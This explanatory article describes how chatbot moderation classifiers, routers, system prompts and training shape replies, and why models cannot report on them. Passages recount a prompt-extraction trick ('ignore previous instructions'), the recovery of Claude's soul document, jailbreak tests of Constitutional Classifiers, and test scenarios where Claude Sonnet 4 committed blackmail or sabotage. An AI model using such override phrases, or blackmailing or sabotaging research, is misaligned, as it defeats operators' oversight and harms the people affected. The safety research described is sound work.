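# Why a chatbot cannot see the system components that shape its behavior

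## What reaches the model when a user sends a message

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Nearly all the widely used ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), an explainer from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, summarizes the training as one task, predicting the next word from the words before it. Training sets the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that stay the same while people chat with the product.

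The model is one part of that product. Its provider, the company or body that runs the chatbot, surrounds it with software that affects what the user reads by filtering messages, choosing between models, adding instructions, looking things up and shortening long conversations. The model produces each reply only from its weights and the context, which is the text the surrounding software passes to it for that reply. A user who asks why the chatbot refused a request or went silent for an hour gets an answer produced from the same two things. If the cause lies elsewhere in the system and changed neither the weights nor the context, the answer cannot depend on it.

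### The path of one message

Suppose a user pastes in forty lines of code and asks whether an attacker could break them. Products differ in how they handle the message, and providers publish only some of the details. Typically, the message passes through an input classifier and then a router, after which the system assembles the context and sends it to the model. The system then samples words from the model's output, and an output classifier checks them before they appear on the screen.

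A moderation classifier is a separate program that scores messages or replies and can block them. Full Fact explains that some are simple rules that catch certain questions, while others are small language models that check incoming questions and outgoing replies. The score goes to the provider's software. If the score is low, the software passes the message on, and the context holds no record of the check.

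If the score is high, the model may never write anything. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, shows a sample of the response an application receives when a classifier declines a request at this stage. The content field is empty. Other fields give "refusal" as the reason for stopping, "cyber" as the policy area, and a usage count of 412 input tokens (word fragments) and no output tokens. Harmless security work can trigger the same category, so the user with the forty lines could well be refused this way. This is an external block, in which a component outside the model refuses the request. In a trained refusal, the model writes the refusal itself because training made such a reply likely. Users can find it hard to tell the two apart, and the model may have no better evidence on the next turn, since a block can leave little or nothing in the history.

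A provider can also choose to send the model reminders or warnings. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) lists six kinds that Anthropic may send Claude when a classifier fires or some other condition is met, including a "cyber_warning". Anthropic adds at least one of the six, a reminder for long conversations, to the end of the user's message, so the model receives text that the user did not type.

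The router decides which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. Once a user reaches the usage limit, smaller versions of both models take over. A classifier can also cause a switch. Anthropic's August 2026 post on its biology safeguards explains that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Routing changes which model's weights process the text but doesn't by itself add anything to the context.

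Software then assembles the context. OpenAI gives a complete example, a single string, in its guide to "harmony", the format that its openly released gpt-oss models use. The string starts with a system message that identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives its knowledge cutoff date, the current date, and a setting for how hard to reason. The developer's instructions and a list of tools follow, then the user's question, then a marker that opens the model's turn. Special markers separate the parts and label who wrote each one.

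The system prompt is the set of instructions that a provider places ahead of the user's messages. (In harmony, despite the name, these instructions sit in the developer's part of the string.) According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in the company's apps starts with one. For current models, the company publishes a single version, which applies to only some of the chats that can't search the web. It keeps the prompts for all other chats unpublished.

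Tools are outside programs, such as search or code execution, that the model requests by writing text. Their descriptions take up part of the context. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template: a sentence announcing that tools exist, formatting rules, a definition of each tool, then the developer's own system prompt, then further settings. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model runs nothing on its own. Other software carries out the request and returns the result as text. In OpenAI's weather example, the model gets a temperature of 20 and a flag for sunshine, but not the name of the service that supplied the reading or how old it was.

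The model's input also includes stored memories and the conversation history. Stored memories are notes that the product saves from earlier chats and inserts into later ones. The history is often only part of the conversation so far, because software removes or summarises earlier parts when the conversation outgrows the available space. This is called trimming.

Some of the model's own writing is removed much sooner than that. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning in a separate channel before they answer, and OpenAI tells developers to drop that reasoning once the answer is complete, unless it leads into a tool call. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for 2 + 2 and then for 9 / 2. When the second question arrives, the context holds the first question and its answer, but not the reasoning. If the user had instead asked how the model got 4, it would have written a new explanation without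 access to its original reasoning.

The new message comes last in the history. The model has no clock, so software inserts even the date as text. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains one placeholder for the current date and time, a few lines from the end.

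The sequence described so far is slightly simplified. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers for Claude Opus 5 review everything the model reads, including memories, search results and files. At least part of the check therefore has to wait until the software has gathered this material, and a page from a web search can trigger a block even if the user's own words are harmless.

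The model then takes the context and computes a probability for every possible next token. Sampling software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a stop marker. In harmony, one stop marker means the answer is complete, and another means the model has requested a tool and other software takes over. Because the draw is random, the same context can lead to different replies.

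An output classifier may check the reply while the model is still generating it. Anthropic warns developers that a refusal can arrive partway through and that they should then discard the partial text. But if the developer has set up a second model as a fallback and the reply is streaming word by word, the second model continues from the partial text, so a single visible answer can contain both models' words. Without streaming, the second model starts over and never receives the partial text.

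What remains goes to the screen, along with items that appear only there, such as error banners and labels. After a switch away from Opus 5, Anthropic displays a notice and labels the response with the model that answered. The text of that notice may not enter the model's context, so the user may know more about the switch than the chatbot does.

### Same context, same answers

The argument that the model cannot report on what it never receives is short enough to write out. The chance of a given reply is

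p(reply | context, weights)

which reads "the probability of this reply, given this context and these weights". The state of the wider system (which classifiers fired, which servers were down, which rules the provider changed last week) does not appear in the expression. It matters only through what it does to the context or to the choice of weights.

Take two states of the system, A and B, and suppose that both produce the same context for the same model, with the same sampling settings. Then for every possible reply

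p(reply | state A) = p(reply | state B)

The replies may differ because sampling is random. But if someone asked the question a thousand times in state A and a thousand times in state B, the two sets of answers would have the same mix of contents, apart from chance variation.

One might hope that the model could pick something up along the way, while it is writing. It can't. The probability of a whole reply is a product of steps:

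p(token 1 | context, weights) × p(token 2 | context, token 1, weights) × ...

The model generates each token from the context, the weights and the tokens it has already generated. Those earlier tokens and the network's intermediate values add no new information, because they too come from the context and the weights.

Tools are an exception because they change the information the model works from. If the model calls a search tool and gets back the provider's status page, its context during an outage differs from its context in a quiet week, and its answers can differ too. Routing is subtler. If state A leads to a large model and state B to a small one, the replies will probably differ because the weights do. But the small model's context need not mention the switch, so the change in weights alters how the answer reads without supplying the fact the user asked about.

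Numbers make the limit easier to see. Suppose a user comes back to a chatbot and asks why a reply never arrived yesterday. Suppose also that an outage causes 50% of such cases, a classifier 30% and a rule change 20%, and that all three leave exactly the same context. (The figures are made up for illustration.) The model will name an outage with some probability x, a classifier with probability y and a rule change with probability z. These cannot depend on the true cause, so the share of correct answers is

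0.5x + 0.3y + 0.2z

with x, y and z adding up to at most 1. The largest possible value is 0.5, which the model reaches by blaming an outage every time. Spreading the answers in proportion to the real causes sounds more reasonable and does worse: 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38% correct. Naming each cause equally often gets a third right.

Improving the model doesn't raise this ceiling, because the calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or skill. A better model could hedge by telling the user that an outage is the most likely cause, with a probability of about 50%. But it would need a decent estimate of the 50, 30 and 20, which nobody put in the context. Any estimate would have to come from its weights, based on what people had written about chatbot failures before training ended. A model could also decline to name a cause, though training tends to push it towards guessing.

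The provider can raise the model's maximum accuracy by changing what it puts in the context. Suppose it adds a line whenever a classifier was responsible, which is 30 cases out of 100. The model can then be right in all 30. The context still looks the same in the other 70, where the best guess, an outage, is right in 50. The maximum is therefore 80 correct out of 100. In general, the maximum is found by counting the cases that have the most common cause for each distinct context, then adding those counts.

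### Three kinds of missing knowledge

This limit applies to information the model never receives. Chatbots also describe themselves poorly for two other reasons, each of which calls for a different kind of evidence. The model is told to withhold some of the information it receives, and other information is stored in its weights in a form it may be unable to put into words.

System status is the plainest example of information the model never receives. In its help page *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features*, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes responds as if it were checking its own systems, although it has no access to logs, network connections or diagnostics. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT writes a line such as "There seems to be an issue with tool access", it is reasoning from the conversation so far. The company advises people to request the action itself, such as saving a note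 to memory, instead of asking whether the feature works. That advice makes sense because the model receives a result, as text, only when it tries to use the tool.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a notice that the user *may* have chosen Claude Fable 5 or a later Fable version and that a safeguard may have redirected the query. The notice is the same whether the user picked Opus 5 deliberately or a classifier diverted the question. Unless an unpublished part of the context marks the difference, the model has the same information in both cases, so it can explain how redirection works but cannot tell whether it happened this time. The notice also gives Anthropic's figure that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, but this is a share of Fable sessions. To estimate the chance that a conversation was redirected, the model would need the share of Opus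 5 conversations that began as requests to Fable, which the notice does not include.

A provider can give a model information it would otherwise lack by putting it in the prompt. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's training data ends before those dates, so Anthropic describes the events in the prompt and adds that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Without this paragraph, Claude would guess about the suspension or deny it if a user asked.

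**Information the model receives but is instructed to withhold.** Fortune (2023) reported that a chatbot's initial instructions usually included one not to reveal them, because companies did not want to make it easy for users to get around the restrictions. A common trick was to tell the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and then print the first five or ten lines of them. This can work because the instructions are in the model's context. A chatbot that denies having a system prompt may therefore have the full text of one. One way to detect this is to obtain the prompt and compare it with the chatbot's answer.

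Where no such order applies, a model can describe its context in some detail. Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions. The model listed rules for using it, including making several attempts to redirect an abusive user and giving a clear warning before ending the conversation. To explain where these rules came from, it said that further blocks followed the core prompt in its context, covering tools, memory, web search and so on. Willison had no copy of those blocks to check this against, but it fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. The model also said that the blocks vary with what is switched on for a session. Unless the text in its context says so, the model inferred this, because it receives only the finished context and not the software that assembled it.

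A model may be unable to state some of the information in its weights. For example, training can change the weights so that the model is likely to refuse certain requests. This tendency exists as numbers spread through the network, which need not contain any sentence describing it. A model might therefore refuse consistently and still give the wrong reason.

The formula above does not limit what a model can say about its own weights, since they are one of the two things the reply depends on. Whether a model can describe its weights or the computations they produce is an empirical question, and the results conflict. SlashGear's *4 Simple Questions ChatGPT Still Can't Answer*, a technology news article, mentions both a paper from the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, which argued that language models lack introspection, and research in which Anthropic claimed evidence for "some degree of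 introspective awareness" in Claude. Even if Anthropic is right, this ability would not help with an outage, and a model with perfect insight into its own weights would still get 50% on yesterday's missing reply.

### Guessing from traces

Contexts are rarely as identical as in the example. An earlier reply may stop mid-sentence, the style of the replies may change partway through a conversation, or the user may type out what the error banner said. A model can sometimes infer from such traces that a particular component was involved.

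How much this helps depends on how strongly the trace is associated with one cause. Suppose, in the missing-reply example, that a half-finished answer sits in the history in 60% of the classifier cases, 20% of the outages and none of the rule changes. Then 28 of 100 cases show the fragment: 18 from classifiers and 10 from outages. The best answer for those 28 is "a classifier", which is right 64% of the time. Of the 72 without a fragment, 40 are outages, so "an outage" remains the best answer. The model can now be right in 58 cases, up from 50. But a user who hears "a classifier stopped my reply" cannot tell that the model inferred this from a sentence fragment, or that more than a third of such answers are wrong.

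Traces can also mislead, because the model receives text without proof of who put it there. Users can add tags to the end of their messages and attribute them to Anthropic, so the company tells Claude in the Opus 4.6 prompt to be cautious with such content when it pushes against Claude's values. The source can be unclear even when nobody is being deceptive, because people can switch models in the middle of a conversation and the model cannot look up which one wrote the earlier messages. Anthropic therefore also warns in the prompt that when earlier messages are attributed to a different model, the attribution "may be accurate".

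The model also can't safely assume that a feature is missing because its context doesn't mention it. Some of Claude's tools have no description in the context until the model searches for them, and Anthropic tells Opus 4.6 to run that search before concluding that it lacks access to something such as the user's calendar. A model that relied on its context alone would tell the user that the feature does not exist.

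## What training leaves in the model before release

A model answers using only its context and its weights. A developer trains those weights in several stages, which use different kinds of text and different ways of scoring it. Every stage makes a very large number of small changes to the same list of numbers.

### How each stage changes the weights

Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers web pages, books and computer code, and software splits them into tokens. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, as it does when writing a reply, but here the training program checks which token actually came next and computes an error:

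error = −log p(actual next token | earlier tokens, weights)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the error, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.61. For every weight, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves all the weights slightly downhill:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

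It repeats this with the next batch of text, and for a large model it goes through trillions of tokens.

The finished model contains the starting weights plus the sum of all those changes, and the individual changes can't be recovered from the sum. If one weight finishes 0.2 higher than it began, a cooking forum may have pushed it up by 0.3 and a court judgment down by 0.1, or two other pages may have added 0.1 each. The model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word if it appeared often enough in the training data. But the training program doesn't save a list of sources with the weights, so a model that names a book from its training data is generating a likely title, not looking one up. The title may well be right, since famous books are in most training datasets.

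A pretrained model continues text, so it might follow a question with three more questions. To make it answer, the developer fine-tunes it on example conversations written by people or other models. The training program computes the same error as before, usually only on the assistant's turns, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the example answers more likely.

A model trained on example answers learns the reasons behind them only if the answers state those reasons. Suppose a policy team argues by email for weeks about how much a chatbot should explain about picking locks, and the model is then trained on two hundred example replies that follow the team's decision. The model learns to write similar replies, but it isn't trained on the emails.

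Developers sometimes deliberately delete the instructions used to generate training examples before training a model on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of safety training at Anthropic, describes test scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations cut the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new examples with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to work openly and within established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The best set brought the rate down to about 3%. These examples contained more ethical reasoning, which the model could learn to imitate without training on the instructions that had produced it.

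In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and something else scores them. A simplified version of the update is

change in weights = step size × (score − average score) × gradient of log p(answer | prompt, weights)

If four answers to one prompt score 8, 5, 4 and 3, the average is 5 and the multipliers are +3, 0, −1 and −2. The first answer becomes more likely and the last two less likely. The update uses nothing else from the scorer, so an 8 has the same effect whether it came from a careful person, a hurried one or a program that checks whether code runs.

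The scorer is often a model. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier method, in which Claude ranked its own responses by how well they fitted its intended character. Anthropic then used the rankings to train a preference model, a network that does the scoring. Claude now also writes training documents, conversations and responses based on a long document about its intended values, according to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of that document. A chatbot that says its manners came from "human raters" may therefore be wrong about its own training.

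The developer may keep thorough records, including the data, the raters' instructions and meeting minutes, but these are stored on the company's computers, outside both the model's weights and its context.

### Where a model's account of its training comes from

Chatbots nevertheless answer questions about their training fluently, because people have written a great deal about how developers train chatbots. A model trained on the web as it was in 2024 has learned from thousands of explanations of ChatGPT. When asked about itself, it can give a similar explanation, and much of it will be true because developers use broadly similar methods. It goes wrong on details that general articles don't cover, such as how many raters its developer hired.

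Developers also deliberately add text about the model to its training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on documents that language models had written in the style of ordinary pretraining data. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others told stories about well-behaved AIs. The team also converted documents about Claude into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled facts better and made up fewer than models trained on the chats.

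Their tentative explanation is that a model picks up most of its facts from documents, and from chats it mostly learns how an assistant uses them. If an example chat states something the model has no other reason to believe, the model might learn that the statement is true, or it might learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about that subject. On this view, a developer who tries to correct a chatbot's account of itself with a few hundred scripted answers could be training it to make things up.

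The researchers also worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without behaving accordingly. In their experiments, models that recalled it better also did better on open questions about values and on the blackmail test, which is somewhat reassuring. But models answered differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think", and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model.

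The remaining source is the context, where a provider can state a fact directly, as Anthropic did with the suspension notice in Opus 5's system prompt. The formatting of the context also affects how a model describes itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small open models questions such as what it feels like to be them, with and without each model's chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. With the template, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", compared with 36% from the same weights without it. Versions of these models from before any chat training gave disclaimers in 12% of answers.

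Chat training, which changed the weights, raised the rate from 12% to 36%, and the template added another 17 percentage points without changing them. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters (weights), so the numbers may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Still, it is hard to treat "I'm just an AI" as something a model has discovered about itself when a few formatting marks make the statement so much more common.

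### Why a new model may not have its own name

A developer has to stop collecting text before it can finish training a model on it. The developer then fine-tunes, tests and launches the model, and journalists and users write about it only after it is out. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came out in late November 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of May 2025. The web pages that describe its launch, price and faults did not exist when the collection ended, and the developer may not have chosen its name by then.

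Anthropic notes in Claude's constitution that the training data is unlikely to reflect what each new Claude model is. A developer can teach a model its name during fine-tuning or supply the name at run time. If it does neither, the model has only the names of older models to choose from, or none. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers questioned Google's gemini-2.0-flash through the programming interface, without the identity text that chat apps appear to supply. The model usually answered that Google had trained it, but it never gave its model name and sometimes claimed not to have versions.

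Other models answer with a predecessor's name. In a Google forum post titled *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that Claude Opus 4.5 consistently called itself Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. One would expect this kind of mistake from training data that ends in May 2025. But the user got the same reply whichever Claude model they selected, so the tool may have supplied the older name or served the older model.

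A larger set of wrong names comes from *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. The researchers built traps that asked visiting agents which model they were. Fifteen models made 16,925 declarations, of which 7,854 (46%) named something other than the model making them. Six of the ten most common wrong names belonged to models that providers no longer served. But those ten names account for only about one in seven wrong declarations, and the counts do not separate honest mistakes from placeholders or evasion.

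### Models that name the wrong maker

More oddly, a model may credit a rival company with its creation. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this behavior, which they called identity confusion. One case that prompted the study was Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek that had appeared to tell users that OpenAI developed it. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed overlapping training data.

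The team collected 27 models and 77 questions about identity. They took questions from the internet and had a language model rewrite them, sometimes switching language, so that a model from an English-speaking country might get its questions in Chinese. Another language model classified the answers. Testing stopped at the first confused answer, and that one answer was enough to count the model as affected. Seven of the 27 were, or 26%. The most common mistake, at 63% of cases, was naming the wrong creator. (The paper's own counts don't quite agree. A later section mentions six affected models, and a breakdown by license adds up to eight.)

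The share depends heavily on the one-answer rule. If a model gets each question wrong with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, its chance of at least one mistake in 77 questions is

1 − 0.99^77 ≈ 54%

So a model that is right 99 times out of 100 would still fail this test more than half the time. The 26% is the share of models that made the mistake at least once under varied questioning, and an ordinary user would see it much less often. The other 20 models did rather well to get through all 77.

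Li and colleagues also tested whether the confused models were copies by comparing how often models used different parts of speech when answering the same questions. Two versions of GPT-2 had very similar patterns, while the confused models differed clearly from the models they claimed to be. The team concluded that the false names were hallucinations and not signs of copying, which seems too strong. The comparison is decent evidence against a company secretly reselling ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence against a company training its own model partly on ChatGPT's answers, because a model can learn to say "I was developed by OpenAI" from such data without matching ChatGPT's ratio of nouns to verbs.

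Spark itself passed the test. By then it answered every question about its identity with the same stock paragraph naming iFlytek. A developer can evidently correct this answer with targeted training, whatever the rest of the data contains.

Some models still misidentify themselves or their developers. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, although the researchers were pressing them to reveal their instructions. In the LessWrong post *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 36 of 102 models named a different model on at least one prompt. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude in reply to "hi". When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

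*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tried to provoke such slips. Krishna and Jain hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures, asked up to three follow-up questions when a model dodged, and held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. Depending on the model, 0% to 82% of conversations included a direct claim to a false identity, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate. These rates don't reflect everyday use, and Krishna and Jain expected the models to do adequately when asked directly. The changes between versions are more informative. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two successive Qwen models from Alibaba. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers strengthened identity training but have not confirmed it.

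How often a model identifies itself correctly can depend heavily on the language of the question. On ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, an undated page of test results with no named author, Claude Opus 4.8 gives its correct identity 67% of the time in Chinese and 100% in German. A model called hy3-preview goes from 1% in French to 98% in Chinese. If these numbers are roughly right, the models have learned their correct names, but the language of the question affects how often they give them. Developers probably write most of their identity examples in one or two languages, so in other languages the model falls back on general web text.

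A model that calls itself by another model's name was not necessarily trained on that model's output, a practice called distillation, though people often take the wrong name as proof. Kilo, a vendor of coding tools, discussed this after users reported that Opus 4.8 sometimes called itself Qwen in Chinese, and concluded that the cause was unknown. The Chinese web contains plenty of text in which an assistant introduces itself as Qwen, so a model could learn the phrase without its developer intending to copy Qwen. Asking the model doesn't help, because it would have learned the same sentence either way.

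Outsiders can identify a model more accurately by ignoring what it says about itself. *Forty Questions* (2026) collected one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color" and compared them with the habits of 94 known models. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model 92.5% of the time, against about 1% for a random guess. Training leaves a usable trace of which model is answering, but detecting it took an outside comparison.

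### The text recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

The best evidence that a model can reveal something real about its training comes from Richard Weiss, who tried to extract Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day of its release. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) recounts that Weiss was used to Claude models making up sections of their prompts, but this time some replies included a "soul_overview" section that seemed unusually specific. He regenerated the reply ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthesis. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* adds that he then had several instances of Claude reconstruct the text together. The result was about 14,000 tokens on Anthropic's mission, Claude's values and how Claude should treat users.

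The repetition was a good clue that the model had memorized the text. If it were improvising and each token had a 99% chance of coming out the same as before, the chance of a 1,000-token passage repeating exactly would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Near-identical passages therefore require probabilities very close to 100% at almost every step, which is typical of memorized text. This isn't proof, because a model can also repeat an invention if the sampling settings allow little randomness. Weiss also found that Claude Opus 4, released six months earlier, could not reproduce the text.

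Only Anthropic could confirm where the text came from. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote that it was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it", including in supervised learning, the fine-tuning on examples described above. She called most of the extracted versions "pretty faithful" but not always completely accurate. She also confirmed that staff had nicknamed the document the "soul doc" and said Claude had clearly picked up on the name. Axios later reported the nickname too.

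Anthropic published the full constitution on 21 January 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, it is over 35,000 tokens long, more than twice the length of the text Weiss recovered. Both openings describe Anthropic as occupying a "peculiar position" and making a "calculated bet". The recovered text denies that this is "cognitive dissonance", whereas Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that they don't consider it a contradiction. The stated mission also differs. These similarities and differences would be expected if Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on an earlier draft, and the constitution's acknowledgements mention a draft from fall 2025.

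So a model can reproduce a long private document from its training mostly accurately, including its nickname, which shows that not everything a chatbot says about its origins is invented. But Opus 4.5 wrongly presented the text as a section of its system prompt. Anthropic had used the document in training and had not placed it in the context. Weiss could not tell from the recovered text how often Anthropic had trained on it, at which stages, or how closely the finished model followed it. Askell said that Anthropic had used it in supervised learning.

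In its published constitution, Anthropic says it hopes to stabilize Claude's character "via training on documents like this one". A later Claude that has learned this passage can truthfully report that Anthropic trains it on such documents, but it would be repeating a statement of the company's plans. If Anthropic dropped one of the planned stages after writing the passage, a model trained on it could still describe the full plan. Researchers have separately tested whether a model can go beyond such texts and describe habits that training gave it. They trained in a habit without ever describing it, then asked the model about it.

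## Refusals made by moderation classifiers, from 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and also used a separate classifier service, the Moderation API, "to warn or block certain types of unsafe content". OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it expected this service to miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. A user who got no answer could have been refused by the model or blocked by the Moderation API.

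In August 2022, OpenAI released a faster version of its content moderation service. According to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), the service was free for developers and used classifiers based on GPT models to judge whether a text was sexual, hateful or violent, or promoted self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind it.

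### Scores, thresholds and actions

A moderation classifier turns a text into numbers. OpenAI's current one returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category. The calling program (the software that sent the text) can then apply a rule to each category:

if score ≥ threshold, take the action

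The action might be to block the text, pass it to a human reviewer or intervene with the user's account.

OpenAI's developer guide includes a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. If it scores 0.85, a site for film students that blocks violence at 0.95 would show it, while a children's reading app that blocks violence at 0.3 would not. The block therefore depends on the app's threshold as well as the violence in the frame. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that developers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate. A message that went through last month can therefore be blocked this month, even if the chatbot's model, the threshold and the wording haven't changed.

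Lowering a threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Two ratios describe the trade-off:

precision = harmful texts flagged / all texts flagged

recall = harmful texts flagged / all harmful texts

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) scores the moderation classifier on each category with a single number that summarizes precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scores 0.950 on sexual content, but 0.673 on instructions for self-harm and 0.637 on threatening harassment. This measure tends to be lower for rarer kinds of text, so the gap may exaggerate how much better the classifier is at detecting sexual content.

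Some false alarms occurred simply because a text mentioned a group of people. To reduce these, OpenAI wrote template sentences that called a subject selfish or foolish, then filled in either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier classifier's score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three openly available classifiers on 13 sets of test texts. On average, the classifiers wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless texts and missed 46% to 59% of the harmful ones. Many of the texts were deliberate attacks, so these rates don't apply to everyday chats. *CorrectGuard* also notes that commercial classifiers often return only a decision, without a score. Then even the company running the chatbot may not know how close the decision was.

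### Before, during and after the reply

If a classifier blocks a message before the model runs, the model writes nothing, and if the classifier acts during the reply, the text breaks off. A classifier can also check a complete reply, as when developers ask OpenAI for moderation scores along with the model's answer. In that case, the model "still generates normally", and the app decides whether to show the result. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If an app blocked everything flagged, the user would then see an external block instead of the model's trained refusal.

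When an app displays text before the moderation check finishes, the user can see a reply disappear. Semafor's *Microsoft’s new AI didn’t want to talk about the Holocaust* (2023) describes a journalist asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot what the Holocaust was. The chatbot declined. In a new window it started to answer, but then a refusal replaced the answer. When the journalist asked why it had deleted the answer, the chatbot apologized and said it had thought "it might be too sensitive".

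Separate software most likely deleted the answer, because a language model can't remove text from a screen unless its provider gives it a tool to do so. The chatbot's explanation sounds like a memory of a decision, but the journalist's question had already mentioned the deletion, and a plausible motive is easy to guess from the subject. The evidence is one conversation with no record of what Microsoft's software did, so the exact cause is uncertain.

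DeepSeek's chatbot erased replies in a similar way two years later. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked about Tiananmen Square, the R1 model began to write about the 1989 massacre, but the text was then replaced with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a list of Chinese Nobel laureates that disappeared as soon as the letters "Liu", for Liu Xiaobo, started to appear. The model had evidently learned the information, since it was already writing it. The replacement message uses "my" and reads as if the model had changed its mind.

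### Why ChatGPT could not output "David Mayer"

Around the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot apparently couldn't produce the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that when people asked who Mayer was, ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer. The text already on the screen vanished, and the error message "I'm unable to produce a response" appeared.

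OpenAI first said in general terms that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later explained that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. A spokesman confirmed the company had fixed the problem.

There was already good evidence that the block came from outside the model. Willison's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* lists five other names with the same effect and notes that only the consumer apps had the problem. Developers who used OpenAI's models through the API could get the names. If training had made the model avoid them, the API would probably have been affected too. The apps and the API may not have served the same version of the model, so this alone isn't conclusive, but the disappearing text also suggests that separate software was responsible.

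Many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT made false and damaging claims about them. A fixed list of blocked names would explain this, and the Journal compared the behavior to an old-fashioned if-then rule. Nobody found a similar reason for David Mayer. Some people suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a film producer, had requested the block, but he denied it. Others suggested a historian, who died in 2023, whom official agencies had confused with a Chechen terrorist using the same name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several other names still produced the error after OpenAI fixed it for David Mayer.

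ChatGPT couldn't have settled the argument, because its model could write the name and the rule that blocked the name was in another program. A model trained later may have learned about the episode from these articles and could recount it accurately, but it wouldn't have a current list of blocked names.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers, a system focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" is a list of allowed and disallowed content, separate from the document about Claude's character. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic used Claude to generate many example prompts and replies from the list, then trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

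Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 generated prompts designed to get past Claude's training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 14% of them on its own, and the system with classifiers stopped 95.6%. About one in seven of the stopped attempts would have failed without the classifiers, so the model's training explains a small minority of the refusals on these prompts. The proportion could be very different for ordinary users, who rarely send such prompts.

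The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. They also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, although this increase could have been due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic later used Constitutional Classifiers in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* acknowledges that the classifiers may occasionally block legitimate requests.

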